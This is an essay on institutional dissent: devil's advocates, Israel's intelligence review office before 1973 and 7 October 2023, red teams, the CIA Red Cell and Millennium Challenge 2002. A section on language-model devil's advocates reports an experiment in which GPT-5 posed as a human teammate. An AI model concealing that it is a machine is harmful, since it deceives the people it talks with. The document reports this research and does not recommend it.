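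By July 1965 Ball was recommending that the United States cut its losses. Johnson questioned him at length in front of the other senior advisers, nearly all of whom disagreed with Ball. A week later the president announced that he would raise American forces in Vietnam from 75,000 to 125,000. Ball left the government in 1966.

Ball meant what he wrote. In his memoirs he explained that Johnson started calling him the devil's advocate so that outsiders who heard about his objections would not think the administration was divided. Ball was irritated when academics later took the title literally. In The Atlantic in 1968, James Thomson, who had worked on Asia policy in the White House, described the effect on the insiders. They periodically invited Ball to make his case. Thomson assumed that Ball felt good for having fought for it and that the others felt good for having given it a full hearing.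 The escalation continued. Thomson called this the domestication of dissenters.

Ball was in a similar position to the advocate in Nemeth's later experiment whom everyone knew to believe the objections. The devil's advocate label may have made it easier to treat his arguments as a routine part of the meeting. But he might have lost the argument under any title, because Johnson feared the political consequences of losing South Vietnam and the advisers who supported the war had larger departments behind them. If Ball had refused the role, he might have lost his access to the president much sooner.

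Alexander George, a political scientist at Stanford, proposed multiple advocacy as an alternative to having one official raise all the objections in *The Case for Multiple Advocacy in Making Foreign Policy* (1972). Several officials who really favour different policies argue for them in front of the president, and a neutral manager keeps the debate fair. George set three conditions. The advocates need roughly comparable resources, including information, staff and bargaining skill. The president or someone close to him must supervise the process, and there must be enough time for debate.

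The manager, whom George called the custodian, handles most of the practical tasks. If an option has no capable supporter, the custodian finds one. If one side depends on another department for its facts, the custodian gets it an independent source or more analysts. George thought the national security adviser could do this, but only by giving up other jobs, such as recommending policies or defending them in public. Someone who wants a policy to win is badly placed to strengthen its opponents. In 1965, a custodian could have given Ball a staff to test the military's forecasts and required the Defense Department to answer his memorandum point by point.

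I. M. Destler, who replied to George in the same journal, doubted that presidents would want such a system or that a powerful adviser would stay neutral. Officials also have reasons to win that are unrelated to the quality of the policy, and a balanced debate can make a poor option look more respectable than it is. The custodian also needs dissenters to choose from. If nobody with enough knowledge disagrees, multiple advocacy turns back into devil's advocacy, because someone has to be told to argue the other side.

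### Giving the role to a language model

A language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, could play devil's advocate without the risk to career and friendships that a person faces. *Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration* (2026) also notes that people in the role can struggle to argue for things they don't believe, which makes their objections superficial. Since 2024 several research teams have tested whether a model does better.

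In *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate* (Chiang, Lu and colleagues, 2024), 350 people in 120 groups predicted whether criminal defendants would reoffend within two years. Each group received a prediction from an AI system that the researchers had deliberately trained on biased data. Some groups had no devil's advocate, and the others had one built on a separate model, GPT-3.5. The devil's advocate challenged either the group's majority opinion or the AI system's prediction, and it either asked a few questions at the start or took part throughout the discussion.

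Of the four advocates, only the one that took part throughout and challenged the AI system's prediction significantly improved accuracy. The effect was small, about 0.14 standard deviations, and its p-value of 0.047 was just under the usual 0.05 threshold. With four advocates tested, one such result could easily be chance. The advocates that challenged the majority, the traditional role, had no significant effect. The researchers suggest that the model's arguments were not convincing enough, and the model, GPT-3.5, was far weaker than current ones. It sometimes repeated itself until people stopped paying attention.

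The groups that predicted most accurately rated their own performance lowest and thought poorly of the information their teammates provided. In the 1986 experiment, too, the groups that enjoyed the process most did worse work. Surveying participants is therefore a bad way to find out whether a devil's advocate helped.

A newer experiment found a much larger improvement, but it tested more than devil's advocacy. Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, gave 138 three-person groups a hidden-profile task about hiring. GPT-5 followed each chat and could summarise the discussion, encourage a quiet member to speak, or argue for an alternative when people seemed to be agreeing too quickly. It had no information about the candidates' qualities. Of the 46 groups without the model, 15 (32.6 per cent) unanimously chose the right candidate. So did 26 of the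 46 groups (56.5 per cent) in which the model wrote to each member privately, and 26 of the 46 in which it addressed the whole group.

Nobody can tell how much of this gain came from the devil's advocacy, because the model used all three kinds of message. Each member's information also pointed to a different candidate, so the groups did not begin with a shared mistake. A group counted as correct only if all three members voted for the right person, and the model made unanimous votes more common in general. Part of the gain may therefore have come from getting people to settle their differences, which is nearly the opposite of a devil's advocate's job. *Bringing Everyone to the Table* (2025), an earlier experiment by Alsobay and colleagues, found that a model could get groups to share more information, but this did not reliably make their decisions more accurate.

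Apart from any effect on accuracy, an AI advocate might make it easier for a junior member to disagree. Lee, Hwang and colleagues tested this in *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (2026), with 96 people in Korea in groups of three "seniors" and one "junior". Written instructions led the seniors to favour a safe option and the junior a bold one, and the junior believed that the seniors' evaluation would affect her pay. Every group did one task without AI and one with it. In half the groups, GPT-4o posted a counterargument about every eight messages. In the other half, the junior could also send it private messages, which it reworded and posted as its own.

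Juniors rated the process more highly when the model only posted its own counterarguments, giving it 4.92 on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.79 without AI. One said that she no longer felt like the only person who stood out. But juniors did not feel safer speaking up. When the model passed on their private messages, they rated the process 2.92 and felt less safe than they had without AI, apparently because they watched the seniors ignore the ideas they had sent. "It's an AI, so I just kind of ignored it," one senior said. These averages come from only twelve juniors in each version. *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reports identical scores for juniors in twelve groups, so it appears to describe part of the same experiment rather than separately confirm the results.

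About 80 per cent of the final decisions still matched the seniors' preference. The tasks had no correct answer, so this doesn't show that the decisions were bad. But juniors who feel better about a discussion that changes very little are in much the same position as George Ball, at least as Thomson described him.

If people dismiss objections because a machine wrote them, hiding the source might help. *When Machines Join the Moral Circle* (Jin, Martinez-Maldonado and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment with 217 students in which GPT-5 posed as a human teammate in discussions of how a self-driving car should choose whom to protect. When GPT-5 played a sceptic, students raised a slightly wider range of moral considerations but rarely changed their final choice. People may hold moral views more firmly than predictions, so an objection to a forecast might have more effect. But an organisation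 could hardly keep deceiving its own staff in this way for long.

An AI's objection is not authentic dissent if someone told the model to object. Chiang and colleagues hoped that models could offer "genuine opposing viewpoints", but their advocate would have argued that a defendant was dangerous or harmless depending on what the group or the AI system had predicted. Whether a model can hold a view at all is a harder question, but for practical purposes its view could be the answer it gives when nobody has assigned it a side. Whether a model is defending its own view may affect how well it argues, since *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment* (2025) found that models are more persuasive when they defend positions they already favour.

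A group could therefore get a model's answer before telling it what the members think, and use that answer as dissent only if it differs from theirs. This would avoid an artificial, assigned objection, but the model may make the same mistake as the group if it was trained on the same sources. Senior members would also still feel free to ignore it because it is a machine. A member who finds the model's objection convincing could raise it as her own, so that the group hears it from someone who believes it.

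## Israel's devil's advocate office since the 1973 war

Israel's Military Intelligence Directorate set up a devil's advocate office after failing to foresee the war of October 1973. The office has challenged assessments about war for about fifty years, whereas experiments on assigned dissent usually last an hour or two and involve people with no careers at stake. English-language accounts call it the Revision, Control or Review Department. Israelis also call it Ipcha Mistabra, an Aramaic phrase from the Talmud that means roughly "the opposite seems right". The office was operating when Hamas surprised Israel on 7 October 2023.

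### The belief that failed in 1973

In the weeks before Egypt and Syria attacked on 6 October 1973, Military Intelligence watched both armies gather near the ceasefire lines. Its head, Major General Eli Zeira, still thought war very unlikely. *Political Priorities, Poor Intelligence Tradecraft, and the Suppression of Dissenting Views* (Hanauer and Connell, 2024) describes the belief behind this judgement, which Israelis call the *conceptzia*, or concept. According to the concept, Egypt would not try to retake the Sinai Peninsula until its air force could support a large ground invasion, and Syria would not attack without Egypt. Egypt did not yet have such an air force, so the concept implied that there would be no war for at least several years.

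The analysts were right that Egypt was weak in the air, but their assessment depended on the mistaken assumption that Egypt would fight only if it could win. President Anwar Sadat wanted to use a war to force Israel to negotiate over the Sinai, and he could do that without defeating the Israeli army. Analysts who accepted the concept could explain troop movements as exercises or defensive measures. Zeira had also been right that spring, when he thought war unlikely, the army raised its readiness anyway, and no attack came.

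At least one officer read the signs correctly. On 1 and 3 October, Lieutenant Benjamin Siman-Tov, a junior intelligence officer at Southern Command, wrote that Egypt's announced exercise might be a cover for war preparations. His superior, Lieutenant Colonel David Gedaliah, did not pass the papers on and left their argument out of the command's own report. Zeira later said that he learned of them only during the official inquiry. Siman-Tov's dissent was authentic and supported by evidence, but it could reach senior officers only through Gedaliah, who disagreed with it.

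### What the Agranat Commission wanted

Shimon Agranat, the president of Israel's Supreme Court, led the inquiry. His commission concluded that Military Intelligence had ample warning of the attack but disregarded it because it contradicted the concept. The commission also objected to the government's dependence on a single assessment. According to an opinion article in The Jerusalem Post, the commission recommended more research at the Foreign Ministry and an independent assessment role for the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service. It also wanted the prime minister to appoint an intelligence adviser to coordinate the agencies and present a unified view.

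Israel did create more research bodies. The Mossad, the Foreign Ministry and the domestic security service, Shin Bet, set up their own analysis departments, and the army's regional commands began writing assessments that competed with those of Military Intelligence. *Lessons from Israel's Intelligence Reforms* (Kuperwasser, 2007) recounts several short-lived attempts to create the post of adviser. The three agencies indicated that they would paralyse and isolate anyone who held it, and prime ministers did not want a go-between either.

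Hanauer and Connell credit the commission with recommending the devil's advocate office as well. Eyal Pascovich does not in his study of the office, *The Devil's Advocate in Intelligence* (2018), published in Intelligence and National Security. The commission's main remedies, an adviser to the prime minister and a stronger Mossad, would have challenged Military Intelligence from outside, whereas the devil's advocate worked for it. Israel still went further than the United States, where a parallel attempt in 1974, described by Marchio, produced no office.

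### How the Revision Department works

The office Pascovich describes has only two officers and a mandate dating from 1975. Since 1983 it has reported to the head of Military Intelligence, which gives it some protection from the research division whose assessments it criticises. Its officers have a right to see intelligence material and can publish their own papers. These rights address much of what went wrong in Siman-Tov's case, because analysts who disagree with a paper cannot block it.

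According to Yosef Kuperwasser, who ran the research division for five years until June 2006, the office's staff were experienced officers with a reputation for unconventional thinking, and the analysts respected them. The staff regularly wrote papers against the division's assessments and sent their memos to the head of Military Intelligence and all major decision makers. They also wrote about sudden changes for the worse that the defence establishment thought unlikely.

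Any analyst could also write a "different opinion" memo disputing their own department's conclusions. Kuperwasser says that senior officers did not criticise those who did, but he admits that analysts seldom used the option. He suggests that the official assessment may already have included their views. Analysts may also have doubted that dissent was as safe as their superiors said. Either explanation would result in few memos, so the number of memos does not show which is correct.

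A Hebrew history of the office, which David Sternberg and two colleagues published in 2023 after seeing internal documents, describes its practical difficulties. According to *Intelligence Supervision*, an INSS review of the book, the founding idea was to "shock, upset, shake, and destabilize". But doing this to colleagues damages working relations, and the critics may lose their place in the discussions where analysts form their views. They then miss details, and the analysts can dismiss their criticism as ill-informed. Sternberg and his colleagues recommend more conversation with the analysts while keeping some confrontation. However, critics who help shape an assessment may become reluctant to attack it.

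The critics also need a definite claim to challenge. According to the book, research papers often state their arguments too vaguely or mix several together. If an assessment says that Hamas is generally deterred but that escalation remains possible, a devil's advocate can hardly dispute it, and hardly anything that happens could prove it wrong. An assessment that gives a 5 per cent chance of a major attack within six months is much easier to challenge.

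Reporting to the head of Military Intelligence protects the department from the analysts but makes it dependent on one general. The book finds that the department's effectiveness rose and fell with the general's trust in its head. Attempts to set up similar offices in the Mossad, in Shin Bet and for the whole intelligence community had little success.

### A record that is hard to score

Most of the department's papers are secret, so outsiders know of only a few cases. Pascovich discusses Israel's withdrawal from Lebanon in 2000, Hamas's victory in the Palestinian election of January 2006, and Hezbollah's missile strike on an Israeli navy ship that July. Sternberg and his colleagues also discuss Syria's secret nuclear reactor and the Arab Spring. Former officials and scholars remember the important cases, so these cannot show how often the department was right. The missile strike also shows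 that a challenge is of little use if it does not reach the people in danger. The ship's crew had not switched on its missile defences because the navy did not believe Hezbollah had a missile that could hit the ship.

Pascovich reports an admission that the department is wrong more often than right. The research division is probably right about most things, so a department whose job is to contradict it will usually be wrong. Sternberg and his colleagues argue that accuracy is the wrong test. They think the department succeeds if it creates competition over how to interpret the evidence, which makes analysts sharpen their arguments and state their assumptions. Their argument has some merit, but this standard is convenient for the department's defenders. Competition that never improves a forecast or a decision would do little for the people the army is supposed to protect.

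In a 2017 paper that now looks prophetic, the department described Hamas forces breaching the Gaza border fence and capturing five Israeli communities and military posts, according to ICGS, an Israeli think tank. Military Intelligence answered that even if Hamas had such plans, it neither intended nor was prepared to carry them out.

Six years later Hamas attacked in much this way, on a larger scale. But the paper described the scenario without predicting it, and an office that writes enough worst-case papers will eventually describe something that comes true. The paper would have been most useful as a source of signposts. Analysts could have identified what Hamas would have to do before such an attack, such as training units to cross the fence, and then watched for those steps.

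### Four warnings in September 2023

By 2023 Israel's leaders had a new concept, that Hamas did not want to lose the economic benefits of calm, including the wages of Gazans who worked in Israel, and that it could not launch a large ground attack. The head of the Revision Department disputed the claim about what Hamas wanted four times in one week. His account comes from a letter he wrote that December, which The Times of Israel's *Head of IDF Devil's Advocate Unit tried repeatedly in September to warn* summarises from a television report.

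On 21 September he sent a note to army and government decision makers. He sent another on 26 September and made the same argument that day in a speech at Military Intelligence's annual strategic assessment session. On 27 September he repeated it in a weekly debate before the head of Military Intelligence.

He predicted that Hamas would soon start a confrontation because Israel and Saudi Arabia were moving towards normal relations and the Palestinian Authority, Hamas's rival, was showing signs of recovery. Both developments threatened Hamas's position, so it had a reason to disrupt them. This was a good challenge to the assumption that Hamas wanted quiet. But the headline of an Israeli television report, which Hanauer and Connell cite, quotes him as having imagined "terrorist attacks and kidnapping attempts". In his published account, he neither claims to have predicted an invasion nor mentions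 Hamas's plan for one.

Others in the army had evidence about the invasion. More than a year earlier, Israel had obtained a detailed Hamas attack plan, which it called Jericho Wall. V., a non-commissioned officer in Unit 8200, the army's signals intelligence unit, warned that Hamas was practising the plan and had forces that knew how to carry it out. A lieutenant colonel replied, "It sounds imaginary to me." On 19 September, two days before the department head's first note, the army's Gaza Division circulated a memo about Hamas's preparations for a mass raid to take at least 200 hostages, according to JNS's *IDF knew weeks before Oct. 7 of Hamas plan*.

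On 7 October, Hamas and its allies killed about 1,200 people in Israel and took about 250 hostages. The department's head had argued that Hamas had a motive to attack, and he could send his argument to everyone who mattered. V. had evidence that Hamas was preparing the means to attack, but had to persuade sceptical superiors. Nobody appears to have combined the motive and the evidence, although the department existed partly to do this kind of work.

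### Why nobody acted

Writing in The Jerusalem Post, a former deputy foreign minister blames the department's place in the hierarchy. Its head worked for the general whose organisation he criticised, and such criticism may damage an officer's chances of promotion. These weaknesses are real, but they would best explain a devil's advocate who kept quiet or softened his argument. In September 2023 the department head objected repeatedly, in writing and in front of that general, and his notes also went to the political leadership.

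Subordination may have had a less direct effect, because the head of Military Intelligence also controlled the department's staff and status. An earlier head, Tamir Hayman, had turned the department into a civilian body. Hanauer and Connell found that by 2024 it consisted of one civilian and a few reservists, too few people to examine every threat Israel faced. But they doubt that a larger staff would have persuaded leaders who were so sure of their view.

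Another explanation is that dissent had become routine. Everyone knew that the department's job was to object, so people may have discounted its objections. This fits the laboratory finding that people respond less to an assigned objection than to a sincere one. But senior officers also dismissed V.'s warnings, which were sincere, so this can be only part of the explanation.

The quality of the evidence probably mattered more. Diplomatic arguments can show that Hamas had a reason to act, but they give little indication of when, where or on what scale. A general could have accepted the department head's case and still expected rockets or a kidnapping. Evidence about training and the attack plan would have made the argument much more specific. According to the article in The Jerusalem Post, the department's small staff had to rely mainly on finished research summaries instead of raw intelligence.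 If so, they had a right to see the raw intelligence but too little time to use it, and they depended on the analysts they were supposed to challenge to decide what was important.

Specialists disagree about how much evidence was available. Bar-Joseph, in *בין שני כישלונות* ("Between Two Failures"), compares 1973 with 2023 and concludes that the later failure was also largely a failure to collect intelligence. After 2021, for example, only three people in the Gaza Division studied the intentions and capabilities of Hamas's ground units, according to Hanauer and Connell. Kuperwasser, in *הסערה המושלמת* ("The Perfect Storm"), answers that Israel had the information but misjudged its meaning. The disagreement matters because a devil's advocate can correct a bad interpretation but cannot supply reports that nobody collected. On whether Hamas was preparing a large raid, Kuperwasser seems closer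 to the truth, since Israel had the plan and reports of the training. Better collection might still have convinced officers who thought the plan was beyond Hamas's ability.

The remedies of 1974 did not help much either. The Agranat Commission had wanted a second opinion on Military Intelligence's assessments, but in 2023 the Mossad agreed with Military Intelligence. About two weeks before the attack, the Mossad wrote that Hamas's leaders in Gaza did not seek a military confrontation, according to Israel National News. Hanauer and Connell note that neither the Mossad nor Shin Bet had collected much intelligence on Hamas's plans, so their agreement with Military Intelligence added little.

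Uri Bar-Joseph thinks conformity in Military Intelligence was worse in 2023 than in 1973. He told Milshtein (2026), in *50 years and one day*, that many people in the directorate had warned of danger before the 1973 war and Zeira ignored them, whereas in 2023 most of the directorate was wrong. That would make a devil's advocate more necessary but also easier to ignore, because he had few allies among the analysts.

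In the early hours of 7 October, after reports of unusual activity in Gaza, the army's chief of staff, Herzi Halevi, ordered Military Intelligence to review its information and question the assumption that Hamas did not want war. Hamas attacked at about half past six that morning. Hanauer and Connell call Halevi's order the first known request from a senior leader for alternative analysis on Gaza.

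### How much an objection should change

Leaders cannot act on every objection, so they need to judge how seriously to take each one. That depends on how often the devil's advocate objects when the official assessment is wrong, compared with when it is right.

Suppose Military Intelligence makes 1,000 assessments and 100 are wrong. Before hearing from the devil's advocate, a reader should give each one a 10 per cent chance of being wrong. If the devil's advocate objects to all 1,000, the reader learns nothing from the mere fact of an objection, and the chance remains 10 per cent. The reader might still learn something from his reasons, but would have to study them.

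Now suppose that he objects to 60 per cent of the wrong assessments and 20 per cent of the right ones.

| | Wrong assessments | Right assessments | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| He objects | 60 | 180 | 240 |
| He does not object | 40 | 720 | 760 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Of the 240 assessments he objects to, 60 are wrong, so an objection raises the chance of error from 10 to 25 per cent. If he does not object, the chance falls to about 5 per cent. This devil's advocate is also wrong more often than right, with three in four of his objections mistaken, but his objections still provide useful information.

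Whether a 25 per cent risk justifies a precaution depends on what the precaution costs. Suppose an unexpected attack would do 100 units of damage, and a precaution would prevent all of it. At a 10 per cent risk, the precaution is worth taking if it costs less than 10 units, and at 25 per cent, if it costs less than 25. The objection therefore changes the decision only for precautions that cost between 10 and 25 units. Those that cost less were already worth taking, and a full mobilisation might still cost too much.

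Some useful precautions in 2023 would have taken little effort. Meir Ohayon, who commanded one of the first battalions to respond, said that one hour's warning would have let him put the local security squads on alert, close the roads and have all his soldiers equipped and outside. Nobody could have kept every unit that ready for weeks, but a leader who took the department's notes seriously could have strengthened the border guard over the holiday without accepting that Hamas was about to invade.

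The result depends heavily on the starting figure. If only 1 per cent of assessments are wrong, the same devil's advocate raises the chance of error to about 3 per cent. This is a serious problem for warnings of surprise attack, because such attacks are rare. Military Intelligence could have agreed with everything in the table and still thought the risk too small to justify doing much.

Repeating a warning adds little evidence. If the chance that an assessment is wrong starts at 10 per cent, the odds are 1 to 9. An objection that is three times as likely when the assessment is wrong as when it is right changes the odds to 3 to 9, or 25 per cent. Four such objections, if independent, would raise the chance to 90 per cent. But the department's four warnings in September 2023 were one person's argument repeated, and a careful reader would have counted them roughly as one. A second objection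 from someone working independently from different evidence adds much more. If V.'s warnings had been equally reliable and fully independent, hearing both people would have raised the chance of error from 10 per cent to 50. The real numbers are unknown, but leaders have good reason to ask whether anyone else disagrees, and why.

A devil's advocate can also make his objections more informative by saying how much he believes them. The Revision Department has to write papers on worst cases it may think unlikely, as well as objections its staff sincerely hold. Readers who cannot tell the two apart will probably discount both. The head of the department could give the probability that each paper is right, and after a few years Military Intelligence could check how often his serious warnings came true.

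### Changes since the attack

After the attack, the head of Military Intelligence decided to strengthen the Revision Department, according to the article in The Jerusalem Post. The article goes further, calling for an independent oversight body, established by law, with access to raw intelligence from every agency and a duty to report to the prime minister, the defence minister and parliament. This body would resemble the adviser in the Agranat Commission's rejected proposal, and the agencies could isolate it in the same way. Legal rights of access would help, but outsiders might still not know which files to ask for. The dispute over who should warn the government goes back to the 1960s, according to a 2025 Hoover Institution brief, so a quick settlement seems unlikely.

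The army completed its investigations of the attack in October 2026. Ben Kimon (2026) reports in *Three years after Oct. 7, IDF changes as Hamas, Hezbollah endure* that Military Intelligence now gives more prominence to minority assessments, less weight to "reassuring indicators" and more weight to objective signs of enemy preparation. In 2023, the wages that Gazans earned in Israel were a reassuring indicator, while the drills near the fence were a sign of preparation. *IDF Chief* (Israel National News, 2026) reports that the new chief of staff, Eyal Zamir, gave V. a certificate of appreciation and told senior commanders that the army must not suppress critical thinking. A harder test will be how commanders treat the next person who gives a warning like V.'s, when nobody yet knows whether it is right.

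The most far-reaching change affects the whole army. According to The Jerusalem Post's *IDF to strengthen reserves, border communities* (2026), the army will base its readiness on what enemies can do instead of what analysts think they intend. It will update its threat scenarios every six months and prepare for a surprise attack on several fronts at once. Misjudging whether Hamas wants quiet, as happened in September 2023, should then do less damage, because the border would have enough troops either way.

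The rule is expensive to follow because capabilities usually last for years, even though intentions can change quickly, so an army that prepares for capabilities has to stay prepared. The army has already more than doubled the forces it assigns to readiness and reserve roles, and Zamir wants it to grow further. Ben Kimon describes mounting strain on manpower, to which three years of war have also contributed. A country can send reservists home when it judges that its enemies don't intend to attack, but if it stops trusting those judgements, it has to pay for soldiers who spend most of their time waiting.

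Analysts can be wrong about capabilities too. Before October 2023, Israeli intelligence thought Hamas could invade with at most a few dozen fighters. An army that applied the new rule to that estimate would still have left the border too weak. No country can prepare fully for everything its enemies could do, so its leaders still have to set priorities. Halevi said in November 2026 that Israel had put Iran ahead of Hamas before the attack (Eichner, 2026, *Former IDF chief*). In *Principles and Reforms for Israel's Intelligence Community*, Tamir (2026) accepts that the army should prepare for the enemy's potential but adds that this does not mean ignoring intentions.

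Preparing a defence against a capability is also much less dangerous than attacking it. Zamir told his commanders that Israel would strike first against anyone who threatens to harm it and builds the means to do so. If officers treat the capability as proof of the threat, a neighbour that arms out of fear looks the same as one that plans to attack. A mistaken strike could start the war the army was trying to prevent, so the army still has to judge intentions before it strikes, and it needs someone whose job is to question that judgement.

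## Red teams

The two main jobs of a red team are playing the adversary and attacking its own side's plan. In Israel in September 2023, a team playing Hamas would have asked what the group's commanders could gain from a raid and how they would get across the fence. That job needs people who understand Hamas. A team attacking the plan would have started with the border defences and looked for ways to make them fail, which takes people who understand fences, cameras and troop rotas.

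In the U.S. Department of Defense press briefing *Gen. Kernan And Maj. Gen. Cash Discuss Millennium Challenge's Lessons Learned* (2002), Major General Dean Cash used "red team" only for people who attack an idea from the day its author starts writing. He called a team that plays the enemy in an exercise an "opposing force". Most people call both red teams. Wired-Gov's *Red Teaming Handbook* (2026) defines red teaming more broadly still, as any independent use of structured, creative and critical thinking to help someone make a better decision.

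### How to set one up

Armed forces have written much of the guidance on red teams. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Red Teaming Handbook* (2021) offers quick techniques for people under time pressure and slower ones for complex problems, and explains how to set up a formal team. Micah Zenko, an American researcher, studied how red teams work in practice. His 2015 book draws on seventeen cases and over 200 interviews, according to the Council on Foreign Relations, his employer at the time. ASIS International's *Book Review* (2020) lists the six practices he recommends.

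Zenko's first rule is that the boss must support the red team. The person who will make the decision should commission the team and tell it which plan or belief to attack, because staff rarely give time or files to a team their boss doesn't care about. The work also has to start early. The British handbook's foreword calls for correcting faulty judgements before they are "cemented in the minds of key decision-makers". Once a minister has announced a plan, a red team can do little to change it, and its criticism may embarrass her.

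Zenko wants red team members to be "fearless skeptics with finesse", people who can deliver unwelcome findings without making enemies. The U.S. Army set up a school at Fort Leavenworth, the University of Foreign Military and Cultural Studies, to train them. The school's *What We Do and How* lists its four subjects as critical thinking, cultural empathy, self-awareness and the mitigation of groupthink.

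A red team should be independent of the planners but know their work well, and these aims conflict. Members who attend the planners' meetings for six months start to think like them, but if they never attend, they may attack a version of the plan that the planners have already dropped. One compromise is to give the red team all the evidence at the start but withhold the planners' conclusions until it has formed its own.

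Zenko also recommends that red teams have a "big bag of tricks", because planners learn to prepare for methods they have seen before. One common technique is the premortem, in which people imagine that the plan has already failed and write down why.

A red team should report directly to whoever commissioned it, and that person has to be willing to act on bad news. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Red Team*, Zenko describes a group of six or seven experts who tested American airport security from 1995. They consistently smuggled weapons and explosives past the screeners and reported this to the aviation regulator, which did little about it.

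His last rule is to use red teams just enough and no more, because constant attack wears people out and soon becomes routine. It is hard to say how much is enough. The British defence ministry's challenge unit ran almost 40 formal exercises in two and a half years, according to Modern Civil Service's *Wargaming and Red Teaming* (2023). Officials evidently wanted the exercises, but the count doesn't measure whether any decision improved.

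### The CIA's Red Cell

George Tenet, the director of central intelligence, created the Red Cell the day after the 11 September 2001 attacks. Clement's *The Early Years of Intel Integration* describes a small group, mainly CIA analysts, that concentrated at first on terrorist threats. Tenet wanted it to tell him things that others didn't and to make senior officials uncomfortable. The Belfer Center's *CIA Red Cell* describes a later, wider mandate to challenge conventional wisdom on "the full range of intelligence challenges".

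Outsiders have seen very little of its work. In 2010 WikiLeaks published two of its papers. One was about what would happen if foreign governments came to see the United States as an exporter of terrorism. The other was about how to keep French and German voters from turning against the war in Afghanistan. The first paper is a good example of looking at one's own country from outside. But readers can easily enjoy and then ignore a paper that describes a scenario without estimating how likely it is.

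The Red Cell's effect on decisions is mostly unknown, although Tenet's successors kept it. It had existed for a year when the agencies produced their mistaken estimate of Iraq's weapons, so a red team on the staff was not enough without someone to direct it at the most important assumption.

### The compound in Abbottabad

By the spring of 2011, CIA analysts suspected that Osama bin Laden was living in a walled compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan. The evidence also fitted another senior terrorist, a drug dealer or a rich recluse. Friedman and Zeckhauser (2013), in *Handling and Mishandling Estimative Probability*, report that roughly 40 intelligence reviews examined the question. They cite the journalist Mark Bowden's account of a March meeting at which President Obama heard very different estimates of how likely it was that bin Laden was there. In a radio interview carried by WUSF (2014), Friedman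 attributed the lowest estimates to a CIA red team.

| Who gave the estimate | Chance that bin Laden was there |
|---|---|
| Leader of the CIA team hunting him | Up to 95 per cent |
| Most people at the meeting | About 80 per cent |
| Michael Morell, deputy director of the CIA | 60 per cent |
| CIA red team, according to Friedman | 30 to 40 per cent |
| Obama's own conclusion | About 50 per cent |

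Shortly before the raid on Osama bin Laden's compound, Michael Leiter, the head of the National Counterterrorism Center, had analysts new to the case review the evidence. Their lowest estimate of the chance that bin Laden was there was 40 per cent. Leiter told Obama that even this was far better than anything the United States had had in ten years.

Obama complained that the spread of numbers gave him "not more certainty but more confusion". Friedman and Zeckhauser think he could have resolved the confusion by averaging. Suppose you find estimates of 40 and 80 per cent equally plausible. The chance that bin Laden is there is then

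0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.6.

For deciding whether to act now, the range tells you nothing that the 60 per cent doesn't.

Their argument is sound if each number is an honest belief. But Friedman also said the red team was deliberately sceptical because its job was to find weaknesses in the intelligence. If its members privately thought the chance was 60 per cent but reported 35, averaging their figure with an 80 per cent estimate would give about 58 per cent instead of 70. A president should ask a red team for its strongest objections and, separately, for what its members actually believe.

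Friedman and Zeckhauser also want analysts to state how far new information could move their estimate. If another month of surveillance would probably move a 60 per cent estimate up to 90 or down to 20, there is good reason to wait. If no information they could get would change it much, waiting only increases the risk of a leak.

Obama ordered the raid, and American forces found and killed bin Laden. This doesn't show that the red team was wrong, since things with a 40 per cent chance happen two times in five. In a separate paper, Friedman and Zeckhauser add that the raid's success doesn't prove it was a reasonable risk. The doubters may have lowered Obama's confidence, but they did not change his decision, and nobody can tell from one outcome whether their estimates were better calibrated than those of the CIA's hunters.

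### Millennium Challenge 2002

In July and August 2002, U.S. Joint Forces Command ran the most expensive war game in American history, at a cost of $250 million. It involved 13,500 people and combined computer simulations with live troops. According to the command's *Millennium Challenge 2002 Final Report*, the game was meant to assess "rapid decisive operations", a concept for winning wars quickly with better information and coordination. Zenko's *Millennium Challenge* (2015) gives the fullest account of both sides.

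The scenario was set in 2007. A Blue team of 350 people under Lieutenant General B. B. Bell represented the United States. Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine general, led a Red team of 90 and played a rogue commander in the Persian Gulf. General Buck Kernan, who headed the command, promised beforehand that Red would be able to win.

Blue sent an ultimatum that ended by demanding surrender. Van Riper concluded that an attack was coming whatever he did, so he struck first. He fired missiles from shore launchers, merchant ships and low-flying aircraft while speedboats full of explosives rushed the American fleet. His forces sent their most sensitive messages by courier and signalled aircraft launches with flashing lights, which gave Blue few radio signals to intercept. Zenko counts 19 ships sunk, including the aircraft carrier, and Van Riper thought it took five or ten minutes.

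Kernan ordered the control group, which refereed the game, to refloat the fleet. He had paratroopers and marines waiting to practise a live landing, and some of their aircraft were available for only 36 hours. General Peter Pace, the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, argued that stopping on the first day would have wasted the other thirteen days. This is a reasonable defence of the reset itself.

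Van Riper also objected to how the exercise was run afterwards, and gave his account in the U.S. Department of Defense's *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002* (2002). From 29 July, he wrote, the exercise director bypassed him and gave instructions to his chief of staff. Controllers had Red turn on its air-defence radars so that Blue could find and destroy them, and refused to let him use chemical weapons. When Blue could not gather enough force to capture four islands, they told Red to script a surrender on two of them. Blue could not find Van Riper's character either, so from 5 August controllers scripted the character's location each day until Blue's special forces killed him as scheduled. By then Van Riper had given up command and become an adviser.

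Kernan answered that Van Riper had treated an experiment as if it were an exercise. Real commanders would have waited for chemicals on a landing zone to disperse, but there was no time for that in the experiment. He denied that anyone had decided the result in advance. But the command's own final report, which Zenko quotes, said that "the end state was scripted" and that this ensured a Blue victory.

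Kernan also had a good argument about the first strike. The live ships had to stay in training lanes near the coast, and the simulation moved the virtual fleet there too, although the Navy would normally have fought from beyond the horizon. Operators had also turned off the ships' automatic defences in the model because they kept shooting at civilian traffic. Van Riper reported that a retired naval officer had rechecked the losses after another software fault was found, and that removing every hit by an air-launched missile saved only one ship. However, this recheck did not correct for the fleet's position. The game is therefore poor evidence that missiles and speedboats could sink a real carrier group in ten minutes.

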